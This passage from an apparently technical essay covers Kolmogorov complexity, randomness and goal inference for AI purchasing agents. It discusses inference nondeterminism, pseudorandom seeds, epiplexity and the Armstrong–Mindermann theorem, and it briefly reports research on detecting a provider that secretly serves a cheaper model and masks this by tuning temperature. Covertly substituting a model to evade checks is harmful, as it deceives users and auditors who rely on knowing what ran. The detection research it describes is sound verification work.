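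(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.289

So a walk that starts at M₁ has a greater than 1 in 4 chance of moving along the chain forever. Müller compares the construction to a computer virus because each computer in the chain mostly emulates slightly altered copies of itself.

Some smaller collections of computers do have stable shares. In one of Müller's examples, a fixed sequence of bits resets every computer in the collection to the same machine, which keeps the walk from drifting away. But he also proved that no such collection is uniquely natural. If a computable rule renames strings one for one, applying it to the output of every computer in the collection produces a new collection that also has stable shares, and each string's old probability passes to its new name. One such rule swaps the company agent's residual with a row of 1,000 zeros and leaves every other string unchanged.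 The residual would then be as probable in the new collection as the row of zeros was in the old one.

He illustrates renaming with a box of gas. One can encode its state by listing the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and neither order is more correct than the other. He concludes that every attempt to free complexity from the choice of machine must fail because it will face this ambiguity.

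Müller's theorems cover only his own method, so his general conclusion is an argument rather than a proof. In any ordinary language, some renamings are much simpler than others. Listing velocities before positions takes a short instruction, but swapping the residual with a row of zeros requires specifying the residual itself, which takes hundreds of bits. Using this difference to defend ordinary languages would be circular, because it is measured in one. Müller is probably right that mathematics alone won't single out a language.

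### How much still depends on the language

An investigator can have good reasons for choosing a language even if there is no mathematical reason to prefer it. One precaution is to choose it before seeing the data, as the counting argument requires. If the exceptions are independent, the chance that a given language would then shorten their description by 20 bits is less than one in a million. Even with a thousand languages, the chance that at least one would do so is under one in a thousand.

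If chance produced a residual, people who choose their languages in advance will therefore rarely disagree about whether it contains a pattern. They can disagree about the company agent's residual because chance did not produce it. If one of them had chosen a language with π built in and found a saving of 370 bits, that would be overwhelming evidence against independent deviations, even if another investigator had found nothing in C. Someone who put the list of exceptions into the language after seeing it would have no evidence.

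Most investigators will think of a rule only after looking at the data, so they should count the bits needed to pick it out from the alternatives they could have chosen. If π was one of a million constants and functions that an investigator might have tried, specifying it takes about 20 bits, which still leaves a saving of about 350. Specifying it in C takes 1,280 bits. If a program's length is supposed to reflect how improbable a rule was beforehand, 1,280 bits implies odds of 2¹²⁸⁰ to 1 against anyone's basing an agent on π. Nobody believes that, so C assigns far too many bits to this rule. People can reasonably disagree about the right number, but anything above 370 would be hard to defend.

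New purchases are a further test. A language with the first 1,000 results built into it doesn't help predict the next 1,000, whereas the π rule predicts all of them. If one in ten of those purchases is an exception, listing the deviations would take about another 469 bits. Zenil warns that languages are not guaranteed to agree quickly as strings get longer, so an investigator may need a lot of data. New data would also distinguish "urgent" from a version of "urgine" that switches at order 1,001, but not from one that switches at order 2,001, so some dependence on vocabulary will always remain.

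For the company agent, "the exceptions have no pattern" is defensible if it means that no known description in C is shorter than the list of exceptions. Without that qualification, the claim is false, which matters for forecasting the agent's purchases. The first 0 after the 1,000th decimal of π is the 1,003rd, so the agent will next take the more expensive offer on purchase 1,003, regardless of the language used to describe its behavior.

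## How knowledge and computing power change what counts as noise

Observers who agree on a programming language may still disagree about what is noise, because some know more than others or can compute more. Anyone who knew that the company's agent followed π could have predicted all 93 of its exceptions. Someone who had the same record and used the same language, but didn't know the agent followed π, would probably have found no pattern.

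### What the observer already has

Side information is anything the observer already has when describing the residual, such as the hospital's order book. It corresponds to y in Kolmogorov's K(x|y).

If the agent is a language model, side information can account for every exception. Suppose a language model does a hotel's purchasing, choosing between two offers on each of 1,000 orders, and takes the more expensive one 93 times. A language model gives a score to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that most current software adds to each score a random number multiplied by a setting called the temperature, then picks the token with the highest total. At temperature 1, an option that scores 3.9 less than its only rival is still picked about 2% of the time.

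A program calculates all these random numbers from a starting number called the seed. Someone who has the seed, the model's weights, the text of the orders and the software can in principle rerun all 1,000 choices. Given this information, the complexity of the residual is close to zero, because a short instruction to rerun the choices describes it.

Suppose the model has a 2% chance of choosing the more expensive offer on each of 900 ordinary orders and a 75% chance on each of 100 orders for fresh food, which makes 18 + 75 = 93 exceptions on average. An observer with the weights can calculate these chances and use them to record the choices in about 0.14 bits per ordinary order and 0.81 bits per food order, or 208 bits in all.

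| What the observer has | Bits to describe the residual |
|---|---|
| The prices and the overall rate of exceptions | 446 |
| Also the weights and the text of the orders | about 208 |
| Also the seed and the software | a short instruction |

The weights don't count towards these lengths. A model with eight billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 128 billion bits to write down, so including them would add far more bits than compressing a 1,000-bit residual could save.

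The last row of the table would be the same for any goal attributed to the agent, including a wrong one, because an observer who can rerun the agent's choices doesn't need to know its goal. The residual's almost complete lack of complexity, given the weights and the seed, is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that the agent minimises cost.

Allowing the list of exceptions as side information would be like building the list into the language. The seed is different because it exists before the first purchase and helps predict the next one.

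The hotel's software might instead draw a new 64-bit seed from a physical source of randomness for every purchase. An observer with a log of those seeds could still rerun everything. Without the log, including the seeds in the description would not shorten it, because they total 64,000 bits. The residual would almost certainly have no description much shorter than 208 bits, even for someone with the weights. It would be random relative to the weights and the orders, but not relative to the log.

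### Rerunning a language model

In practice, rerunning a model often gives a different result. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order of addition can change the total. If a typical program adds 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. Smaller errors of this kind slightly alter a model's scores and occasionally change which token scores highest.

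Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that the model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when asked 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The temperature was zero, so the software added no random numbers and always picked the highest-scoring token. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other 8 as New York City. Because each token depends on the ones before it, one difference can lead to many more.

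The variation came from other people's requests. A server handles several requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Thinking Machines point out that all the requests together fully determine the server's output, but a single user can't see the others, so the differences look like chance to that user. When the researchers used software that keeps the same order of additions for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The software was slower, though. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

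Hardware and number format also affect a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, again without random sampling. Test scores varied considerably when the software stored numbers in a common 16-bit format, BF16, and hardly at all when it used 32 bits. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) offers a way to reduce the differences in output between number formats, but the method doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

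An AI's output can be repeated exactly under controlled conditions. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs that matched to the last bit on two machines with the same type of chip, although a different type gave slightly different scores. *CoRun* (2026) tested random sampling with a fixed seed on three models, with 32 prompts each. Each prompt produced the same output, of at most eight tokens, whether it ran alone or in a batch of 32.

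Having the seed still helps a lot when the chips or the software differ. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched between an original run and a check that used the same seed. Their check predicts each token from the original text before it, so one mismatch doesn't affect later predictions. If an observer with the hotel agent's seed mispredicted 20 of its purchases, or 2%, identifying them would take about 138 bits, plus 10 to specify how many there were. Small rounding errors could therefore leave much of the residual unexplained, even for someone who has the weights and the seed.

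Knowing the seed can also reveal changes that don't show up in ordinary statistics. Karvonen and colleagues imagined a provider that secretly runs a cheaper, less precise version of a model and hides this by adjusting the temperature so that the tokens are as surprising on average as the proper model's. Given the same text and reference model, a detector that relied on this average did little better than chance, while one that had the seed remained accurate.

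### Seeds that are too expensive to find

Suppose the hotel's software used a single 64-bit seed for all 1,000 purchases, and nobody recorded it. An observer with the weights can describe the residual in 208 bits using the model's probabilities, but there is a much shorter description, made up of the seed and an instruction to rerun the choices, that takes little more than 64 bits. Independent choices with the same probabilities would almost never produce a residual with such a short description.

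To find this description, the observer could try every seed. They wouldn't have to run the model for each one, because its scores don't depend on the seed if each order is a separate request. There are 2⁶⁴ seeds, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so at a billion a second the search would take about 585 years. Yet after about 400 purchases, almost certainly only one seed would fit the record, so the observer would have enough information to identify it and would lack only the time to do so.

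A million such computers could finish in about five hours, so a 64-bit seed wouldn't stop a determined investigator. But each additional bit doubles the work. With a 128-bit seed, the same million computers would need about 10¹⁶ years.

These estimates assume that there is no faster method than trying the seeds one at a time. Some generators do have weaknesses that allow shortcuts. Cryptographers therefore set a stricter standard, which Finzi and colleagues use. A pseudorandom generator G is a program that quickly stretches a seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits, such that no fast test can tell the result from coin tosses. More precisely, let D be any test that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. If s is a random seed and u is a string of n coin tosses, then

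|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]| = ε(k)

where the advantage ε(k) eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every further power. An equivalent condition is that no fast program that reads the string from the beginning can predict the next bit appreciably better than by guessing.

Nobody has proved that such generators exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A possible example is multiplying two large primes, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. A proof that one-way functions exist would also show that P ≠ NP, which is an open problem. Much of modern encryption depends on one-way functions, and most cryptographers believe they exist because many attempts to break the best candidates have failed.

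Pseudorandom strings are not random in Martin-Löf's sense, because his tests have no time limit and so can try every seed. The mathematician John von Neumann joked that anyone who makes random digits by arithmetic is "in a state of sin". Finzi and colleagues reply that he overlooks how well the method works. If a standard sorting program ran noticeably slower on pseudorandom numbers than on truly random ones, timing it would be a fast way to tell them apart, which the definition of pseudorandomness rules out.

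The same reasoning applies to betting on an agent's next deviation. If a fast betting strategy earned more against pseudorandom deviations than against random ones, we could use its winnings to tell the two apart, which no fast test can do. Deliberate deviations could in principle be pseudorandom too, so even if every fast test failed, that would not show the deviations were accidental.

### Structure that a limited observer can learn

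In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. They call it epiplexity, from "epistemic complexity". It comes from a two-part description whose model has a time limit. Let X be a source that produces strings of n bits with certain probabilities. Among the programs that run within the time limit T, let P* be the one that minimises

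|P| + the average of log₂ 1/P(X)

Here |P| is the program's length and P(X) is the probability it gives to the string that X produces. The program must be able to calculate this probability for any string, and also to generate strings with those probabilities, within the time limit. The two parts of the minimum are the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy:

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = the average of log₂ 1/P*(X)

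Epiplexity is the structure the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random. For n fair coin tosses, the best program gives every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is tiny and the entropy is about n bits. If a source produces either 010101… or 101010… with equal probability, both quantities are small. When Finzi and colleagues estimated both for a large collection of small greyscale images, over 99% of the information counted as random, mostly because the exact brightness of each pixel is hard to predict.

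Their Theorem 9 is about pseudorandom generators. For an observer limited to polynomial time, the output of a generator with advantage ε(k) satisfies

n − 2 − nε(k) < H(G(s)) ≤ n + c

S(G(s)) ≤ c + nε(k)

where c is a constant. When nε(k) is small, nearly all n bits therefore look random, and there is almost no structure to learn.

The proof uses a counting argument. Suppose a fast program P shortens some n-bit strings by at least 20 bits. It must assign each of them a probability of at least 2^−(n−20), and since probabilities add up to at most 1, there are at most 2^(n−20) such strings. Coin tosses therefore produce one of them with probability at most 2⁻²⁰. Checking whether P shortens a string by at least 20 bits is itself a fast test, so a pseudorandom string passes it with probability at most 2⁻²⁰ + ε(k).

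The same holds for any other number of bits. Adding up the probabilities for savings of 1 bit, 2 bits and so on up to n shows that P saves at most about 1 + nε(k) bits on average, so the entropy is close to n. Because one short program gives every string the same probability, entropy and epiplexity add up to at most n plus a constant, so the epiplexity must be very small.

The theorem doesn't give a number for the hotel's agent. It describes what happens as seeds get longer, so trying all 2⁶⁴ possible 64-bit seeds counts as a constant amount of work, however long it takes. It also covers strings that resemble fair coin tosses, whereas the agent makes exceptions less than half the time.

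### The same string under a different time limit

Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which counts only programs that finish within a given number of steps, gives the opposite result. If a generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits, a program containing the seed and the generator can print the output quickly. The output's time-bounded complexity is therefore little more than 128 bits, although by Theorem 9 its time-bounded entropy should be close to a million bits.

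The time limit on Kolmogorov complexity applies only to running the program. Finding the program may take far longer, because the seed must be found first. Epiplexity avoids this by requiring one program to do well on average over all the seeds, which a program containing a single seed can't do because it predicts one output perfectly but is useless for nearly all the others.

This advantage depends on treating the data as the output of a source. If X always produces the same string, the best program may include the seed, and the entropy falls to zero. A recorded residual is also a single string. Time-bounded entropy can measure how well a fast observer would have predicted such residuals before learning the seed, but it can't show that a particular residual has no short description.

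Finzi and colleagues considered a version for single strings and found that it fails. Without a time limit, one can define a string's structure as the shortest model part of any nearly optimal two-part description, provided that the model is a program that always stops. This condition excludes an interpreter, which runs its data as another program, because some programs never stop. With a time limit, the interpreter can stop when the time runs out, so it can serve as the model for every string. Because the interpreter is short, the definition then gives every string almost no structure, however regular the string is.

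Both measures are correct. The hotel agent's residual has a pattern, because the seed and the rerun instruction describe it briefly. But someone who has to forecast the agent's purchases without the seed, and lacks the computing power to search for it, should treat the exceptions as independent events with the model's probabilities. If the forecaster is given the seed, their entropy also drops to about zero.

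### An experiment with hidden cells

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour is the only 1 among the three, or if its left neighbour is 0 and at least one of the other two is 1.

One experiment trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the row that rule 30 produces after four steps from a random row of 32 cells. The network's input was the starting row with its first h cells hidden, where h ranged from 0 to 5. The hidden cells act like a seed that the network doesn't have. When five cells are hidden, 2⁵ = 32 starting rows are consistent with the visible cells.

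By the end of training, the network's average error was about h bits for the whole final row, the lowest possible given the hidden cells. But the computing power needed to reach this level grew exponentially with h. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the network learned something like running every possible starting row through the rule and discarding those that didn't fit the cells it had seen so far. This is the same kind of search as trying every seed, on a very small scale.

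The estimated epiplexity also rose with the number of hidden cells. The program that produces the data only has to apply rule 30 and leave out some cells, but a good predictor must also infer them. Epiplexity describes the observer's best model, which can be more complicated than the process that produced the data. Finding a lot of learnable structure in a residual would therefore not show that the agent itself contains that much structure.

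### How far to trust the estimates

Nobody can search all the programs that run within a practical time limit, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how many bits are needed to describe the trained network. Their simpler method tracks the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts each new piece of data, and adds up how far it exceeds its final value during training. If the loss falls a long way over a long period, the network has presumably learned a lot. They admit that this method isn't rigorous. A more careful method takes 2 to 10 times as long and typically gives estimates several times smaller, though the two mostly agree on which data have more structure.

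A more serious problem is that networks may fail to find a good program even when one is short and fast. In another experiment, networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. They quickly learned rule 15, which sets each cell to the opposite of its left neighbour, so 48 steps simply shift the row by 48 places. They made slow but continuing progress on the more complex rule 54, and none on rule 30. Finzi and colleagues conclude that rule 30 produces the maximum possible time-bounded entropy and no epiplexity.

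That conclusion doesn't follow from their definition. A short program can apply rule 30 directly, which takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates per row, far less work than training the networks. It predicts the final row with certainty, so the true time-bounded entropy is about zero at the computing budgets they used. They mention that using only one type of network and one training method is a source of error, but expect such errors to be small in most cases. Here the error is as large as it could be. The experiment shows that rule 30 looks like noise to networks of this type trained in this way, not that it must look like noise to every observer with the same computing power.

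Like a file compressor's result, an estimate of this kind can reveal structure but can't rule it out. It also needs far more data than most agents' records contain. The estimates for the 64-cell rows covered 100 million tokens, while the hotel's agent has made 1,000 purchases.

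## Where goal inference puts an agent's deviations

An investigator who could predict every purchase an agent makes might still not know which purchases serve its goal. The hospital's agent pays more for urgent orders, and at least two explanations fit. It may want low prices on ordinary orders and early delivery on urgent ones. Or it may want only low prices but misjudge urgent orders, perhaps because it compares prices badly under a deadline. Its 20 other expensive purchases might also be choices it wanted to make, mistakes with a cause, or the result of chance.

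These explanations attribute the deviations to the goal, to the planner that turns the goal into behaviour, or to chance. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a field that infers goals from behaviour, have often attributed them to chance. They assume "noisy rationality", under which the probability that an agent takes an action grows exponentially with the action's value. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) object that people's errors are often systematic, and that methods based on random error lead to wrong conclusions when errors repeat. A researcher who applied such a method to the hospital's 73 urgent orders would conclude that the agent wanted to pay more on every one.

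### One policy, any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the agent's whole policy, or its action in every possible state, so watching it for longer would teach him nothing. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) fits the policy π if p(R) = π. Policies are deterministic, so chance can enter only as pseudo-random choices, which the observer can also predict.

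Consider an agent with two states, a routine order and an urgent one. It always takes the cheaper offer on routine orders and the more expensive offer on urgent ones. All of these pairs fit:

| Explanation | What the planner picks | Reward on routine orders (cheaper, expensive) | Reward on urgent orders (cheaper, expensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants low prices, errs on urgent orders | Highest reward if routine, lowest if urgent | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
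| Wants high prices, errs on routine orders | Lowest reward if routine, highest if urgent | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Perfect optimiser | Highest reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Mirror image of the perfect optimiser | Lowest reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Indifferent | The same policy, whatever the reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line because, for any policy π, the planner can ignore the reward and always return π.

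An observer can see an agent's policy and learn nothing about its goal. Suppose the only candidate goals are low prices, high prices, and low prices unless the order is urgent. The agent has four possible policies, and a planner assigns one of them to each goal, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners. Whichever goal the agent has, 16 of the 64 planners produce the policy the observer saw. If he began by thinking all 64 equally likely, whatever the goal, the observation does not change the probabilities of the three goals.

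Acting on the wrong guess can lose the agent reward. Suppose the observer builds a helper to place orders for the agent. The helper's regret is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the helper earned. If the helper guesses wrong on every order, it may earn −1 each time when it could have earned +1, a regret of 2 per order. Tossing a coin cuts the expected regret to 1 per order, and no policy can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that every policy has at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function.

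### Why simplicity doesn't choose

Results of this kind usually no longer hold once the observer prefers simple hypotheses, so Armstrong and Mindermann's main theorem is more surprising. They measure the Kolmogorov complexity of each pair as a whole and show that the last three pairs in the table, which they call degenerate, are always within a few bits of the simplest pair that fits.

To see why, let (p, R) be the simplest pair that fits. A program that contains p and R needs only a short extra instruction to apply p to R and produce the policy π. Another short instruction defines a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and a third defines a planner that picks the highest reward. This planner and reward make up the perfect optimiser, so its complexity is at most K(p, R) + c, where c is the length of the added instructions. Reversing the signs gives its mirror image, and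 an equally short construction gives the indifferent pair.

The same trick works in plain English. "Choose the offer with the lower price unless urgent" describes what the hospital's agent does in 408 bits. Putting "want to " in front adds 64 bits and makes it a description of what the agent wants. Someone could put the same words in front of the full 556-bit description, which includes the list of 20 unexplained purchases, and claim that the agent wanted exactly the purchases it made. Putting "no goal, just " in front instead would add 112 bits and describe all the purchases as habits.

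The description language affects the proof through c. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, meaning one where the added instructions are short. They admit that the theorem fails in a language that abbreviates the intended pair to "0" and gives every other pair an extremely long code. The invariance theorem doesn't exclude such contrived languages. For ordinary languages, though, the assumption seems safe, because picking the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

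Limits on computing time don't help much either. One measure of complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. The perfect optimiser has to run π once for each available action to find out which one earns the reward. With two offers, it takes about twice as long as π alone, which adds one bit on this measure. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a stricter measure that adds the running time itself. The indifferent pair still does well on it because its planner doesn't use the reward. The other two pairs also do well if their planners can read the reward's source code, since they can then detect that the reward depends on π's choice and run π only once.

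Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the degenerate pairs can be mixed. For example, the two-state agent might be indifferent on routine orders and a perfect optimiser on urgent ones.

### When the intended goal is the shortest description

The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are simple, but not that the intended pair is any more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, at least for people. A full account of human error would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. When Slovic and Tversky tested a puzzle about risky choices in 1974, participants disagreed about which choice was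 rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

A critic can accept the theorem and still trust simplicity. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, and the shortest way to produce the policy may be to run the intended planner on the intended goal. A chess program has a move for every position, and there are far too many positions to list, so the shortest description of its moves may well be a search routine plus the rule that checkmate wins. An "indifferent" description would contain the same routine and rule, plus an instruction to treat the result as a habit. The intended pair would then be the shortest of all, by the length of that instruction.

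On this view, the arguments for the conjecture don't address whether some other program produces human behaviour more briefly than the intended pair does. The intended pair may be very complex, but so is human behaviour. The critic can add that the same reasoning would undermine physics. One could replace laws acting on an initial state with an empty initial state and a "law" that lists everything that will ever happen. Few people think that this makes simplicity useless for finding laws of nature.

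The critic is right that the conjecture remains unproved, and "within a few bits" also covers large differences in probability. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, the 64 bits for "want to " mean odds of 2⁶⁴ to 1. But the reply depends on the assumptions that the agent really works by applying a planner to a goal and that no shorter program produces the same behaviour. These are plausible for a chess program written that way, but much less clear for a person, or for a neural network that nobody designed as two separate parts.

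The reply also has trouble distinguishing a planner and reward from the pair made by reversing both. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this reversal changes the complexity of any pair by at most a constant c. For example, "maximise savings" describes an agent that values savings and picks the best option, while "minimise cost" can describe an agent that values spending and always picks the worst option. The second phrase is three characters shorter, so if complexity is measured in plain English at eight bits a character, the odds are about 17 million to one in favour of the agent that values spending and always fails. In a language where the word for savings was shorter than the word for cost, the odds would favour the other agent.

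A longer record can outweigh most differences in vocabulary, but not this one, because a pair and its mirror image predict the same purchases. To choose between them, the observer has to assume something like "agents succeed more often than they fail", which is sensible but doesn't come from the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this sort of premise a normative assumption.

Whether this matters depends on the observer's purpose. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the same theorem, compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as relativity predicts. A physicist could use either theory to make predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict the same behaviour, but an AI trying to satisfy those preferences would act very differently depending on which account it used. A commenter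 on the post imagines one AI deciding that people don't really want the coffee they drink, and another deciding that they do want heroin and avoid it by mistake. *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a related distinction between Dennett's intentional stance, which people take to predict behaviour, and a "preference stance", which they take to find out what someone wants and provide it.

### Scoring a goal by assuming the rest is random

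A researcher who only wants to know how well a goal predicts behaviour can fix the planner in advance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do this with a score they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They start with a utility function U, which plays the same role as a reward. For each average utility that an agent could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single choice, this policy takes action a with probability

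π_β(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / (the sum of exp(β × U) over all available actions)

Here U(a) is the expected utility of a, and β measures competence. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more and more reliably. MEG is the predictive advantage of the best-fitting β over random guessing. With k available actions, this is

MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [log π_β(a) − log(1/k)]

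where the average is over the actions the agent actually takes. For several decisions, one adds up the terms.

In their example, a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives a score of 0.19 nats out of a possible 0.69, or 0.28 bits out of 1.

The company's agent took the cheaper offer in 907 of its 1,000 purchases. If the cheaper offer is always worth +1 and the other −1, its MEG for low prices is 0.554 bits per purchase, or 554 bits in total. That total equals the 1,000 bits of a plain list minus the 446 bits expected if the exceptions are independent. MEG therefore measures how much the goal shortens the record, without counting the bits needed to state the goal.

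The hospital's agent has the same score for low prices, because it also took the cheaper offer 907 times. MEG treats its 73 urgent purchases as random slips, along with the 20 unexplained ones. If U rewards low prices on ordinary orders and high prices on urgent ones, the score rises to about 859 bits. If half of the two-state agent's orders are urgent, it takes the cheaper offer half the time. Its score for low prices is then zero, the same as for an agent that tosses a coin, even if its goal is low prices and it errs on every urgent order.

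MEG, like any saving in bits, would be the same if the agent had taken the more expensive offer 907 times, though the best-fitting β would then be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that an agent doesn't fail so consistently by accident, but they mention that one could instead give such agents a negative score.

When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. If the class is broad enough to include functions that reward particular actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because it perfectly optimises a utility function that rewards exactly what it does. They avoid this by letting utility depend only on outcomes, such as where the mouse ends up. They mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests a difficulty, because a utility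 function that rewards exactly the observed policy is only slightly more complex than the policy itself.

An older proposal uses this difference in complexity as the measure. It counts a policy as goal-directed to degree g if, for some utility function and some beliefs about the world, every policy that does at least as well is at least g bits more complex than the utility function and beliefs combined. A reward built to match the policy gives a g of about zero, because it is as complex as the policy. But "whatever maximises U, given these beliefs" describes an ideal policy in only a few more bits than U and the beliefs, so the version for agents with limited resources also counts computing time and memory. A strong chess program could then score highly, because recognising checkmate is far easier than finding the moves that lead to it. The purchasing agents would score close to zero, however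 well "minimises cost" predicted their behaviour, because comparing two prices takes hardly any more work than stating the goal.

More recent work tries to distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that doesn't use it. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, a 2025 method by Everitt and colleagues tests a model's abilities under controlled conditions, works out the best behaviour possible with them, and then measures how readily the model uses them. If the hospital's agent could compare prices on urgent orders when asked, it would be harder to explain its expensive purchases as mistakes. McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, asks whether the reward in a general measure of intelligence has to be arbitrary and proposes intervention complexity as a standard one. Even if this reward worked for comparing agents, it wouldn't show which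 reward a particular agent pursues.

### Does relativity rule out objectivity?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Much of their argument concerns how precisely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any cheese, to eat now or keep for later, and it may or may not run after a replacement. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain number of minutes. More generally, they ask how one could distinguish a goal with n conditions from the same goal with one more. They insist that the problem goes beyond vague words, because even with fixed definitions of "cheese" and "intention" it would be unclear what counts as wanting cheese.

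In a small example of the problem, MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best policies for an agent on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge and a region of goal squares. As they enlarged this region from one square to four, the agent's MEG for the true goal fell, because more policies would do well at it. Its MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those were its goal.

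But an experimenter could answer many questions of granularity. "Any goal square" and "the nearest goal squares" predict different behaviour if something blocks the nearest ones. It is also easy to test whether the mouse is interested in a replacement by replacing the cheese. Until someone does the test, the finer goal is underdetermined, but so are most claims about what would happen in new conditions. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that behaviour can't decide between goals, but only when the goals predict the same behaviour everywhere.

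They also argue that the measurements become intractable when agents influence each other. If two mice race for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical obstacle, but it doesn't show there is nothing objective to measure. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, yet every string has a definite complexity once the description language is fixed.

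A measure that depends on a language or a model can still be objective. The 554-bit figure depends on the goal, the available actions and the assumption that slips are random, but anyone who makes the same choices will get the same number. Given a long enough record, observers who use different languages should also agree that "low price unless urgent" describes the hospital's agent better than "low price".

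So relativity supports a weaker conclusion, that a system has no single degree of goal-directedness independent of the goal and the model. Rajcic and Søgaard sometimes seem to want no more than this. They are open to the view that measures of goal-directedness are useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in appropriate settings. It doesn't follow that the choice between goals reflects only the observer's framework. That stronger claim is most plausible for the division between goal and planner, where the rival accounts predict the same behaviour, so no amount of data favours either.

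### What behaviour reveals when the goal is known

An observer who knows an agent's goal can learn a great deal from its behaviour. Levine illustrates this with a doctor choosing between two treatments when a hidden condition determines which one works. Suppose treatment A works only on patients with the condition and B only on those without it. An experimenter varies the share of patients who have the condition and tells the doctor the share each time. If the doctor wants to cure as many patients as possible and switches from B to A when the share reaches 40%, the doctor must think A's cure rate among patients with the condition is 1.5 times B's rate among those without it, because 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1.

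An observer who doesn't know the goal could also explain the same switch by supposing that the agent thinks the treatments are equally effective but cares 1.5 times as much about curing patients with the condition. Only the product of effectiveness and importance affects the agent's choices, so its behaviour in this experiment can't separate the two.

Levine presents a general theorem by Richens and Everitt for the case where the observer knows the utility function. The experimenter changes parts of the environment or hides some of the agent's observations, and tells the agent about each change. If the agent's regret stays below a small δ in every case, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility, for almost all environments of a certain kind. The model is exact when δ is zero, and its error grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The theorem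 also assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect the parts of the environment that its utility depends on, so the agent has no long chains of consequences to plan for.

The limit on regret is an assumption about the planner that leaves little room for systematic mistakes, so the observer can read the agent's choices as evidence of its beliefs. A companion result by Richens, Everitt and David Abel allows more failure. It covers agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of n steps in sequence. Even if such an agent usually fails, the observer can estimate from its policy how likely each action is to lead to each new state, with an error proportional to 1/√n.

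Someone could test the hospital's agent in a similar way, by sending it urgent orders for which the more expensive offer would arrive later. If it wants early delivery, it should take the cheaper offer, but if it merely reacts to the word "urgent", it should keep paying more. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the result of every such test but could still defend either explanation by adding a flaw to the planner. However, the claim that the agent wants early delivery and its planner fails exactly when the expensive offer is slower would need independent support.

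The agent's code might reveal its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against Bob and decides to stay in. One possible program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if that chance is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's confident manner and stays in if it is below one half, because she is attracted to him and wants him to win. Both programs make the same move, but reading their code shows which Alice wants money. This works only if the variable called "probability of winning" really represents that probability, and the numbers inside a neural network aren't labeled.

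## A test case: are language models' errors systematic or incoherent?

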